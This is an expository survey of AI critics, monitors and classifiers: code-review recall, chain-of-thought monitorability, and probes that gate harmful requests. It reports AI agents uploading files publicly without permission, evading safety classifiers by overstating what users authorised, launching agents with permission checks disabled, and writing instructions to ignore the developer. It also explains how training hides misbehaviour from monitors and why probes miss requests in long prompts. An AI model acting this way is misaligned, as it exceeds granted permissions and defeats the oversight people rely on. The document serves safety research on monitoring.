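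The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on code written by the same model it runs on.

This evidence is limited because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. The rates also leave out bugs the reviewer missed, including any it missed because it shares the writer's blind spots.

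The test of known faults described earlier is more informative about misses, and its results are less reassuring. The reviewer's recall was consistently lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex-written code when the reviewer had fewer tokens to use.

### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make comments that maximise

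P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Checking a comment takes the reader time, even when the comment is right. The following examples use invented numbers and measure a programmer's time in minutes.

| Possible comment | Chance it is correct | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Cost of a false alarm | Value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Customers may lose data | 40% | 300 | 15 | 20 | 93 |
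| A calculation is probably wrong | 70% | 40 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| A calculation might be wrong | 30% | 40 | 10 | 20 | −12 |
| A note contains a typo | 99% | 1 | 2 | 20 | −1.2 |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.4 × 300 − 15 − 0.6 × 20 = 93. A comment is worth making if

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

The threshold is about 11% for the possible data loss and 50% for the wrong calculation. For the typo it is above 100%, so the comment isn't worth making even if the reviewer is certain. These thresholds differ between projects, so OpenAI's documentation explains how a team that cares about typos can instruct the reviewer to flag them.

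### Should the training verifier and the reviewer be the same?

The formula also helps explain Trębacz and colleagues' advice against using one verifier for both training and review. Suppose that in training, checking takes no time and a false alarm is as bad as losing one minute. The threshold for the wrong calculation then falls from 50% to 1 ÷ 41, or about 2.4%. A training verifier set to that threshold would give a programmer far too many doubtful comments.

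By itself, this is a reason to use two thresholds, which one model could apply under different instructions. The difference in information is harder to remove, because a deployed reviewer lacks the extra task details available in training. It often has to use incomplete instructions and the conventions of the existing code to infer what the programmer wanted.

Teams can supply some of the missing information by writing rules for their repository. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a notification that another OpenAI product relies on. Renaming it looks harmless, and the code still compiles, but the other product stops receiving it. In OpenAI's main test of such cases, reviewers given written rules reported 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% without them. Broad rules easily produced unnecessary comments, so teams still need to decide which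 requirements are important enough to write down.

The same verifier can be used during and after training when the task itself contains all the requirements. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the flaws in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. They used the scores as rewards to train a model that writes proofs. That model also learned to verify, and in the most demanding tests the final version did both jobs, using its lists of flaws to revise its proofs. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

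The same verifier can serve both training and use for proofs, because a gap in the argument is a fault in either setting and the verifier doesn't have to guess what the author intended. The critiques also go to a model, not to a person who might lose patience after several false alarms. These conditions would nearly hold for a coding agent working from a complete specification, but not for a programmer with a half-explained request.

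Even with proofs, a verifier's approval is weaker evidence once its scores have been used to train the model that writes them. Trębacz and colleagues give good reasons for using separate verifiers to train the writer and to check its proofs, but they report no experiment comparing this with using one verifier for both.

### What a critic can learn to exploit

A critic is itself judged during training, so it can learn to exploit its human raters. For example, it can list many suspected faults, which makes it more likely to include the one a rater is looking for. It may also get credit for a claim about an obscure programming library because checking the claim would take too long. McAleese and colleagues limited these problems by telling raters about a known bug and asking separately about bugs the critic had made up. But the known bug only helps raters check whether the critique found it,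 and they still have to assess every other claim.

Shao and colleagues found a more direct loophole in their own first design. An expert had scored each proof, and apart from a check on format, the verifier's reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because its fifth step is invalid. A verifier that gives it a 0 but wrongly faults the second step still earns the full reward. Training then reinforces a critique that would lead the author to look for the error in the wrong step.

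To stop the verifier from earning full reward for an accurate score with invented reasons, Shao and colleagues had experts grade its critiques and trained a second judge on those grades. This "meta-verifier" checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier's grades were used for both the reward and the final evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning to get high grades from the meta-verifier without writing better critiques.

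### Critic-RM: a critique that feeds a score

A critique can also help a reward model reach its score. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed Critic-RM at Meta to do this without a stronger model as a teacher. They started with pairs of answers for which the better one was already known, mostly from human comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten critiques of each answer, each with a mark out of 10. The researchers kept a pair only if the preferred answer had the higher average mark. The same model then ranked the critiques and kept the best two for each answer or, in another version, combined them into summaries.

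Critic-RM's training began with writing critiques and then shifted towards predicting which answer people preferred. To judge an answer, the model writes a critique and then scores the answer using the question, the answer and the critique. It can also write several critiques and average the resulting scores.

The version that ranked critiques scored 90.5% on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models. An ordinary reward model trained on the same training pairs scored 86.4%. Averaging over 32 critiques raised the critique version's score to 91.0%. Most of the gain came from questions about safety, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to 94.1%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. Yu and colleagues report an overall improvement of 3.7–7.3% over standard reward models and language-model judges.

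The critiques were also useful by themselves. A small Llama model that used them to correct its reasoning reached about 74% accuracy, compared with 72% when it used critiques from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

The filter has a weakness similar to the loophole in DeepSeek's first design, because a critique can favour the right answer for a false reason. In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues used the scores only to compare answers or pick the best of 16. Those results can't show whether Critic-RM would stay reliable as a training signal, where the judged model could learn to write answers that get favourable critiques.

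### False, trivial and persuasive comments

Programmers leave many model-written comments unresolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three coding agents on public Python projects. Programmers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

The researchers then read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 67, the agent's suggestion was wrong, including four cases in which it had invented something about the code. In another 112, the programmer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 11 the programmer dismissed the comment as worthless. But in 114, the programmer had accepted the comment without marking it resolved. The fact that a comment is unresolved is therefore an unreliable sign that it was bad. Most unresolved comments received no reply.

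*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) used a stricter measure, whether a suggested change ended up in the code. This happened with 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. In the reviewer described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs, and a further step checks their findings to remove false alarms before anyone sees them. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but that figure excludes false findings that they believed or didn't bother to mark.

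A wrong critique does the most damage when it is convincing. OpenAI acknowledged that its trainers sometimes labeled answers wrongly because of bugs CriticGPT had invented. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how the way a model's advice is presented affects such mistakes. People checked facts in model-written sentences with help from an assistant that searched for evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence.

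Seeing the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to about 85% when the assistant was right, but made them significantly less accurate than people working alone when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% when the assistant was right and did not measurably lower it when the assistant was wrong. With more practised raters, the evidence alone did not help, and showing everything lowered their accuracy overall.

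Fact-checking differs from code review, but the result suggests that a critic should make its evidence easy to inspect. A code critic can do this by supplying a failing test for the programmer to run, since a fluent explanation mainly persuades them to agree.

### What a finding proves, and what silence leaves open

CriticGPT reviewed a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder named "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir", and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name could pass the check. A programmer can test this by creating a folder named "/safedir-old" and seeing whether the function opens a file in it. The programmer doesn't need to know how reliable CriticGPT is or how OpenAI trained it.

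When a critic reports nothing, the code may be sound, or the critic may have missed a fault or judged it too minor to mention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on how people use automated advice. This research distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems the tool didn't flag. Evidence attached to a critic's comment can help people avoid errors of commission, but when the critic makes no comment, they have no claim or evidence to check.

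When an AI reviewer finds no problems in code, people can mistake that for approval. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, its reviewer posts a short confirmation when it finds no issues, but a person still has to approve the change. Trębacz and colleagues have seen programmers at OpenAI rely on an AI reviewer for verification, and warn that people may take its thumbs-up to mean that code is safe to deploy. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in a set of popular projects, 58.77% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review were reviewed only by agents. People may have looked at some of these without leaving a comment.

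When a critic reports no problems, how far to trust that result depends on the critic's recall, the share of real problems it catches. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured recall using bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They gave review agents the changes that had introduced those bugs, without telling them that anything was wrong. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, listed 71.9% of the bugs among its top five findings, up from 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. For bugs that people had discovered only after the change was merged, the figure was 64.2%. Results were up to 25.5% worse on two large private codebases, where more of the bugs could not be seen from the changed lines alone.

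Suppose that 20% of changes contain a serious bug and a reviewer catches 64% of them without raising false alarms. After a clean review, the chance of a serious bug is

(0.20 × 0.36) ÷ (0.20 × 0.36 + 0.80) ≈ 8%.

The review has more than halved the risk, but about one in twelve of the changes it passes still contains a serious bug. Even this estimate holds only if the reviewer catches unknown bugs as often as it caught the known ones in the test.

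When a critic finds no fault, repeating the review can give stronger evidence that there is none. In the hardest tests of DeepSeekMath-V2, the model kept revising a proof until it passed 64 separate checks or ran out of attempts, and the proofs that experts accepted as complete had passed all 64. If a critic has a 50% chance of missing a fault on each check, independently of the others, five checks will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But if 5% of faults are of a kind that the critic never recognises, at least 5% will get through however often it checks.

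## Monitors: judges that watch and raise alerts

A monitor can raise no alerts for months, over millions of sessions, and the developer then has to work out whether the judged model behaved well or the monitor missed bad behavior. When a critic finds no problems, the same doubt applies to only one piece of work.

### Actions, reasoning and activations

Suppose a coding agent uploads a customer's spreadsheet to a public website. A monitor that reads only actions can detect the upload, but it may not be able to tell whether the agent knew the file was private. If the agent wrote in its chain of thought that it had instructions to keep files local but that a public link would be quicker, a monitor that reads this has evidence of intent, possibly before the upload starts. A probe can respond even earlier, even if the agent writes nothing down, but a person or another model still has to find out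 what happened.

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and longer reasoning is easier to monitor. The monitor can be less capable than the model it watches. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, GPT-4o was very effective at detecting reward hacking by a stronger model when it could read that model's reasoning.

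OpenAI's main measure of monitorability is

score = recall × (1 − false positive rate).

A monitor scores zero if it flags everything or nothing. One with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.81. If the judged model then stops writing down its plans and recall falls to 50%, the score drops to 0.45, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Monitorability therefore depends on both the judged model and the monitor.

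### From a flag to an investigator

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. The monitor read each session afterward, including the agent's tool calls and chain of thought, and graded anything suspicious by severity. OpenAI said the more serious cases reached human reviewers within 30 minutes. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that these reviewers came from OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. It adds that a faster monitor might eventually check actions before the agent takes them, which would make the monitor a gate.

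One objection to this arrangement is that a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. A member of OpenAI's monitoring team accepted the concern, but thought it made sense for now to rely mainly on the most powerful models, because most of the misbehaviour the team had found came from an excessive drive to finish the task. The team also checks each session with several monitors, including older models.

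By October 2026, OpenAI's monitoring had four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation. The probes read the model's activations at every token and pass on suspicious cases for closer examination.

Layers like these make it practical to look for rare misbehaviour, but they reduce recall somewhat. In the following invented example, 100 of 10 million sessions are bad, and each layer examines only the sessions flagged by the previous layer.

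| Layer | Recall | False positive rate | Bad sessions left | Good sessions left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe | 95% | 1% | 95 | 100,000 |
| Reviewing model | 90% | 2% | 86 | 2,000 |
| Investigating agent | 90% | 5% | 77 | 100 |

People now have about 177 cases to read instead of 10 million, and more than two in five are actually bad sessions. But the recall of the whole chain is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77%, lower than any single layer's. A bad session that the probe misses never reaches the more capable judges later in the chain.

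### What OpenAI's monitor found

The March figures cover five months and tens of millions of coding sessions. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

The 1,000 alerts don't show how often the agents misbehaved, because many came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI staff provoked the agents to test the monitor. The genuine cases included agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task, for instance by trying to upload files to the public internet.

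Six months later OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In October and again in January, models uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user. Those dates probably fall within or close to the five months covered by the March figures. In another incident, an unreleased Astra model added instructions to the summaries it wrote for its own later use, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

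All of this could be consistent with the March figures. An unauthorised upload may well not count as coherent scheming, and several of the incidents happened in training, whereas the March system monitored internal coding work. Fried and Sabin don't say whether a monitor caught the incidents at the time. OpenAI's alignment research lead, Kai Chen, told them that the company had not had enough security controls to catch them and that its models had advanced faster than it expected.

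### What an empty alert queue proves

The monitor raised no top-severity alerts across a large number of sessions, but the strength of that evidence depends on the monitor's recall for the behaviour in question.

Let p be the chance that a session contains the behaviour and R the monitor's recall for it. A session then triggers an alert with probability p × R. (False alarms don't matter here, since there were no alerts at all.) The chance that N sessions pass without an alert is

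(1 − pR)^N ≈ e^(−pRN).

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when pRN equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

p < 3 ÷ (N × R).

If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of the queue staying empty would have been less than 5%. With N at 20 million, one possible reading of "tens of millions", the bound is as follows.

| Recall for the behaviour | Upper bound on its rate | Expected cases at that rate |
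|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 in 6.7 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 3.3 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 670,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 67,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 6,700 | 3,000 |

If the monitor would have caught half of all scheming, OpenAI can be fairly confident that there were at most a handful of cases. If it would have caught one case in a thousand, there could have been thousands. If nobody knows the recall, the lack of highest-level alerts puts no upper limit on the number of cases, however many sessions the monitor has read. Recall here must mean the share of cases that would have triggered an alert at the highest level, because a monitor that noticed scheming but graded it as moderate would also have raised no highest-level alerts.

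The formula treats all sessions alike, which can make the bound look tighter than it is. Suppose a model would only ever sabotage work on its own successor's training code, and only 2,000 of the 20 million sessions involved such work. Then N should be 2,000. Even with a recall of 50%, the bound for those sessions is 3 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000), or 0.3%.

### Why recall is hard to measure

OpenAI's best public evidence about recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. By the same arithmetic, if employees reported, say, 30 cases and the monitor caught all of them, its miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 3 ÷ 30, or 10%.

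However, the cases that employees notice tend to be the obvious ones, which a monitor is also likely to catch. For example, a monitor might catch 95 of 100 conspicuous incidents and 10 of 100 well-hidden ones, while employees notice 20 of the conspicuous incidents and none of the hidden ones. The monitor will have caught about 19 of the 20 that employees noticed, which suggests a recall of 95%, but its true recall is 105 out of 200, or just over half.

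Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would avoid this bias, but it is impractical when the behaviour is rare. If one session in a million is bad, investigators have to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding a single case. At five minutes a session, that is 250,000 hours, or 125 years of work for one person, and a single case would give them almost no information about recall. Investigators can do better by reading sessions that a second, more sensitive monitor scores as slightly suspicious, as long as the two monitors don't miss the same cases.

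OpenAI also evaluates its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current traffic. Recall is easy to calculate on recorded or planted cases, but these have the same limitation as the known bugs used to test OpenAI's code reviewer. A model that hides its behaviour well is by definition missing from the recorded incidents.

Ambiguous intent creates another problem, because a monitor's recall depends on which cases count as bad. An agent that uploads a file without authorisation may be disobeying an instruction or may have misunderstood it. Suppose there are 100 unauthorised uploads, and in 10 of them the agent clearly knew the rule. The monitor flags 9 of those 10 and 40 of the other 90. Its recall is 90% if only knowing violations count, and 49% if every unauthorised upload does. Readers can't interpret a published recall figure unless the developer also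 states which definition it uses.

Often only the chain of thought distinguishes the two kinds of upload, so a monitor's recall for deliberate misbehaviour depends heavily on whether models keep writing down what they intend.

### How reasoning becomes less informative

In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published a joint position paper on this dependence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Penalties based on a monitor's verdict can teach a model to evade the monitor. Letting training judges read only the final output is a precaution against this, but it doesn't fully protect the reasoning.

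*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) identifies two ways in which training pressure on a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning. The simpler one is generalisation. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may learn to write safe-looking reasoning too.

The other follows from the policy-gradient update. An attempt consists of a chain of thought c and an output o, and its probability splits into two parts:

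log π(c, o | x) = log π(c | x) + log π(o | x, c).

The update multiplies the gradient of the whole expression by the advantage, so it reinforces the reasoning along with the output, even if the judge never read the reasoning. Suppose that half of a model's chains of thought mention a loophole, and that the judge sees 60% of the outputs that follow them as safe, compared with 80% when the reasoning doesn't mention the loophole. If an output that looks safe gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0, the average reward is 0.7. Reasoning that mentions the loophole then averages 0.1 below that and reasoning that doesn't averages 0.1 above it, so training makes the model mention the loophole less often.

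Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each mechanism, and the remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training. Their work suggests that keeping judges away from the chain of thought is necessary but not enough.

A model can also inherit uninformative reasoning, because developers sometimes train a new model to imitate an earlier one's outputs. If the earlier model learned to keep certain things out of its reasoning, the new one may learn to do the same. This makes mistakes hard to undo, because the effects of a training error may turn up in a later model after the developer has corrected the original error. Even if the earlier model was easy to monitor, imitation could do harm by teaching the new one that reasoning should look a certain way.

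The third cause is that models have less need to write down their intermediate results. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount in each step of computation. To solve a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in, as a person does with long division. As long as models need to do this, a complicated plan has to pass through text that a monitor can read. A model that can do more in each step can work out more of its plans without writing anything down.

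#### OpenAI's November 2026 study

Monitorability is awkward to track from one model to the next because measuring it requires cases of misbehaviour to detect. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a team at OpenAI therefore studied two abilities that could weaken monitorability: how well a model performs without any chain of thought, and how well it can change its reasoning on request (controllability).

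The team found that performance without a chain of thought improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning the model as it stands after pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as though the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens every time. Lowering this number is the whole aim of pretraining, so the result is uncomfortable. The ordinary route to a more capable model also makes its visible reasoning less necessary. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two, and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for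 their own models.

Models' ability to control their chains of thought can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on model-generated data. This finding was less reassuring than OpenAI's March results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI made more than 13,000 tasks by adding an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words, to problems from existing tests. Thirteen reasoning models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many detected that they were failing but still didn't comply. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the rates only slightly.

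In the March study, controllability also fell as reinforcement learning went on. It dropped by more than a factor of ten in one 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Olmo 3. The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability doesn't make this result wrong, because the November model was small and trained on mathematics. But developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low.

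A monitor's recall depends on what a model does, and these two abilities only show what it could do. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and writing in lowercase is very different from concealing a plan. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This matters particularly to OpenAI because monitorability is a central part of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to justify training and deploying its models.

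The decline had already become a public issue with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra's chain of thought revealed less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Press reports attributed this to a new architecture that reportedly passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, and so does more computation before each token. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Pachocki has also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

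### When the monitor's evidence enters the reward

The penalties described earlier were deliberate, but some developers have put pressure on the chain of thought by accident. An error in Anthropic's training code exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the reward in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of error, ran it over past training runs, and found that graders had been reading the reasoning of several of its models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

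Showing a grader the model's reasoning does harm only if the reasoning affects the score. But even a grader told to check only whether the task is finished may give an attempt a lower score if the reasoning contains a plan to cheat. A monitor that relies on the same reasoning can then lose its evidence.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental run where training judges could see the model's reasoning, signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the chain of thought rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the judges could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

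These numbers could easily mislead somebody who watches only the alerts. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the hacks that the model mentions and 20% of the silent ones. Its overall recall falls from 82% to 65% over the run. If the number of hacks rises by 26% over the same period, the number of alerts barely changes.

#### Redwood Research's review

OpenAI investigated whether its own accident had done similar damage and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It shared a draft with outside reviewers at Redwood Research, who mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. They said OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern they would have had about deploying the affected models if they had known only about the mistake.

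Two findings reassured the reviewers. First, giving a grader access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on its scores. When OpenAI slightly varied the prompts of graders that couldn't see the reasoning, those graders agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the grader that could. Second, the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Together these results rule out a large and obvious effect.

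They don't rule out a small effect on something rare. Redwood thinks that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, in which case OpenAI's comparison could not have detected a 1% change caused by access to the reasoning. In the review's example of such a change, the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the trajectories that the faulty grader scored, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. OpenAI used this grader for 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, so the penalty would affect about 15 trajectories in every million. (The review multiplies the two shares incorrectly and gives a figure ten times as high.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change.

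The size of the training run determines whether so few examples could teach a model anything, but OpenAI keeps that size secret for commercial reasons. Redwood assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion to the number of trajectories. If the reasoning causes one ten-thousandth as much variation in the reward as everything else, 100 million trajectories would put as much pressure on it as 10,000 trajectories whose reward depends only on the reasoning. If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, which is a guess, a 1% disagreement between graders would affect up to 1.5 billion tokens. Even a tiny fraction of a frontier training run may involve more training than most published experiments on how quickly reasoning becomes less useful to a monitor.

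OpenAI partly answered this by training models under deliberate pressure on their reasoning. The properties it measured didn't change, even though all but one of these models had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, including how confident the reasoning sounded. But a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals might disappear much faster, so Redwood asked OpenAI to test for something closer to that. It also suggested a more useful statistic for the original comparison: the average difference between the scores of graders with and without access, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

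Redwood put the chance that the accident had suppressed signs of misaligned goals at around 3%. Even if it had, Redwood expected a monitor to catch harmful actions about as well as before, because the model would probably still have to reason about an action to carry it out. But developers would learn less about the model's motives. They might miss early evidence that something was wrong, and later models trained on the model's outputs might inherit the problem.

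Redwood also acknowledges that its review relies partly on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI answered the most important questions by adding to its post, but it still hasn't published the evidence for some of its claims. A reader who assumes good faith will find the post reasonable, but Redwood says it would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

Finally, Redwood thinks that imitation of earlier models and the spread of training pressure from outputs to reasoning may well matter more than this small amount of accidental grading. A developer could eliminate every such accident and still end up with uninformative reasoning. The mistakes are still evidence of how carefully laboratories check their training. When 8% of episodes expose the reasoning to the grader, an engineer who inspects the grader's input in 100 random episodes has about one chance in 4,000 of missing the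 problem. A separate error affecting Opus 4.6 exposed fewer than one sample in 10,000. Finding it by hand would take about 30,000 inspections, so automatic detection is the only practical check for errors that rare.

### Training for informative reasoning

If training can accidentally make reasoning less informative, deliberate training may be able to do the opposite. The difficulty is doing this without putting a monitor's verdict in the reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. This stage needs no monitor and no labels marking which outputs are bad.

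The quantity they reward is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a given task it is

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty about the output after reading the reasoning.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug honestly half the time and deletes the failing test the other half. Before reading the reasoning, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which it will do, the same as for a coin toss. If the reasoning always makes the outcome clear, it carries the full 1 bit. If it lets the observer predict each outcome correctly 90% of the time, it carries about 0.53 bits. Reasoning that reads the same whatever the agent does next carries none. Bland reasoning therefore gets little reward, even though nothing in the training program marks deleting tests as wrong.

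Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had been deliberately made less informative. One had learned to compress its chain of thought, another had learned to evade a monitor, and the third had been trained on invented documents. All three became easier to monitor. In models that hadn't been altered this way, the method made unsafe responses easier for monitors and probes to predict, and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. Reasoning and output also became more consistent with each other across the experiments.

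This is the most promising response so far to the decline OpenAI measured, but it has limits. Mutual information by itself gives the highest score to a chain of thought that merely repeats the output in advance, which would help a monitor predict an action without explaining it. The researchers also chose the kinds of damage in the three test models and could measure them. Frontier models go through much longer reinforcement learning, so a developer would need to check that the improvement survives it.

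The method also does little to address the possibility that worried Redwood most, which is that a model has a goal that doesn't affect its behavior in training. An observer would learn nothing about the output from a mention of that goal, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to mention it.

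## Classifiers: judges that allow or block

A classifier used as a gate can stop an agent from leaking a file, because software acts on the classifier's verdict before the agent sends the file. When a monitor flags a leak, the agent has usually sent the file by the time an investigator opens the alert.

### From a score to an automatic action

A classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The rule is

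flag the prompt if σ(f(X) + b) > τ,

where X stands for the model's activations as it reads the prompt, f is the probe, b is a constant, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold.

Other software acts on the classifier's decision. It can refuse the request, cut off a half-written answer, pass the request to a less capable model, or deny an agent permission to run a command.

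Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by counting a one-percentage-point rise in false alarms on ordinary prompts as heavily as a ten-point rise in missed attacks. Attacks are so rare that even a low false alarm rate would affect far more ordinary users than there are attackers.

Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. It set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls a "safety margin". Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so an attacker who fools the classifier slightly may get only the harmless requests in this margin past it.

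### Who tries to get past the gate

A classifier can check a user's request, the model's output or an agent's proposed action. When it checks requests or outputs, the people who adapt to get past it are mostly outside users. A user who gets a refusal can reword the request or ask the model to disguise its answer. The model may do so, but only because the user asked.

A classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions has to handle attacks from outsiders too, because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read (prompt injection). But the agent also adapts to the classifier, because a refusal gets in the way of finishing its task.

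Agents sometimes work around gates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports that internal monitoring caught the model evading safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. The monitoring caught these behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a figure that excludes any cases it missed.

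### Gemini probes and long inputs

A probe can decide whether to allow or block a prompt with little extra computation, because it reads activations that the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to classify every prompt. But they trained most of the probes on short prompts, and a Gemini user can paste in an entire codebase.

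The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, so the prompt looks harmful. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, where the rest is harmless code, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the harmful request.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a stray high score, a 200-token prompt has a 0.02% chance of containing one, but a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages, so a single stray token has less effect and a short harmful passage still produces a high score. The probe also learns how much weight to give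 each token, as an attention probe does.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

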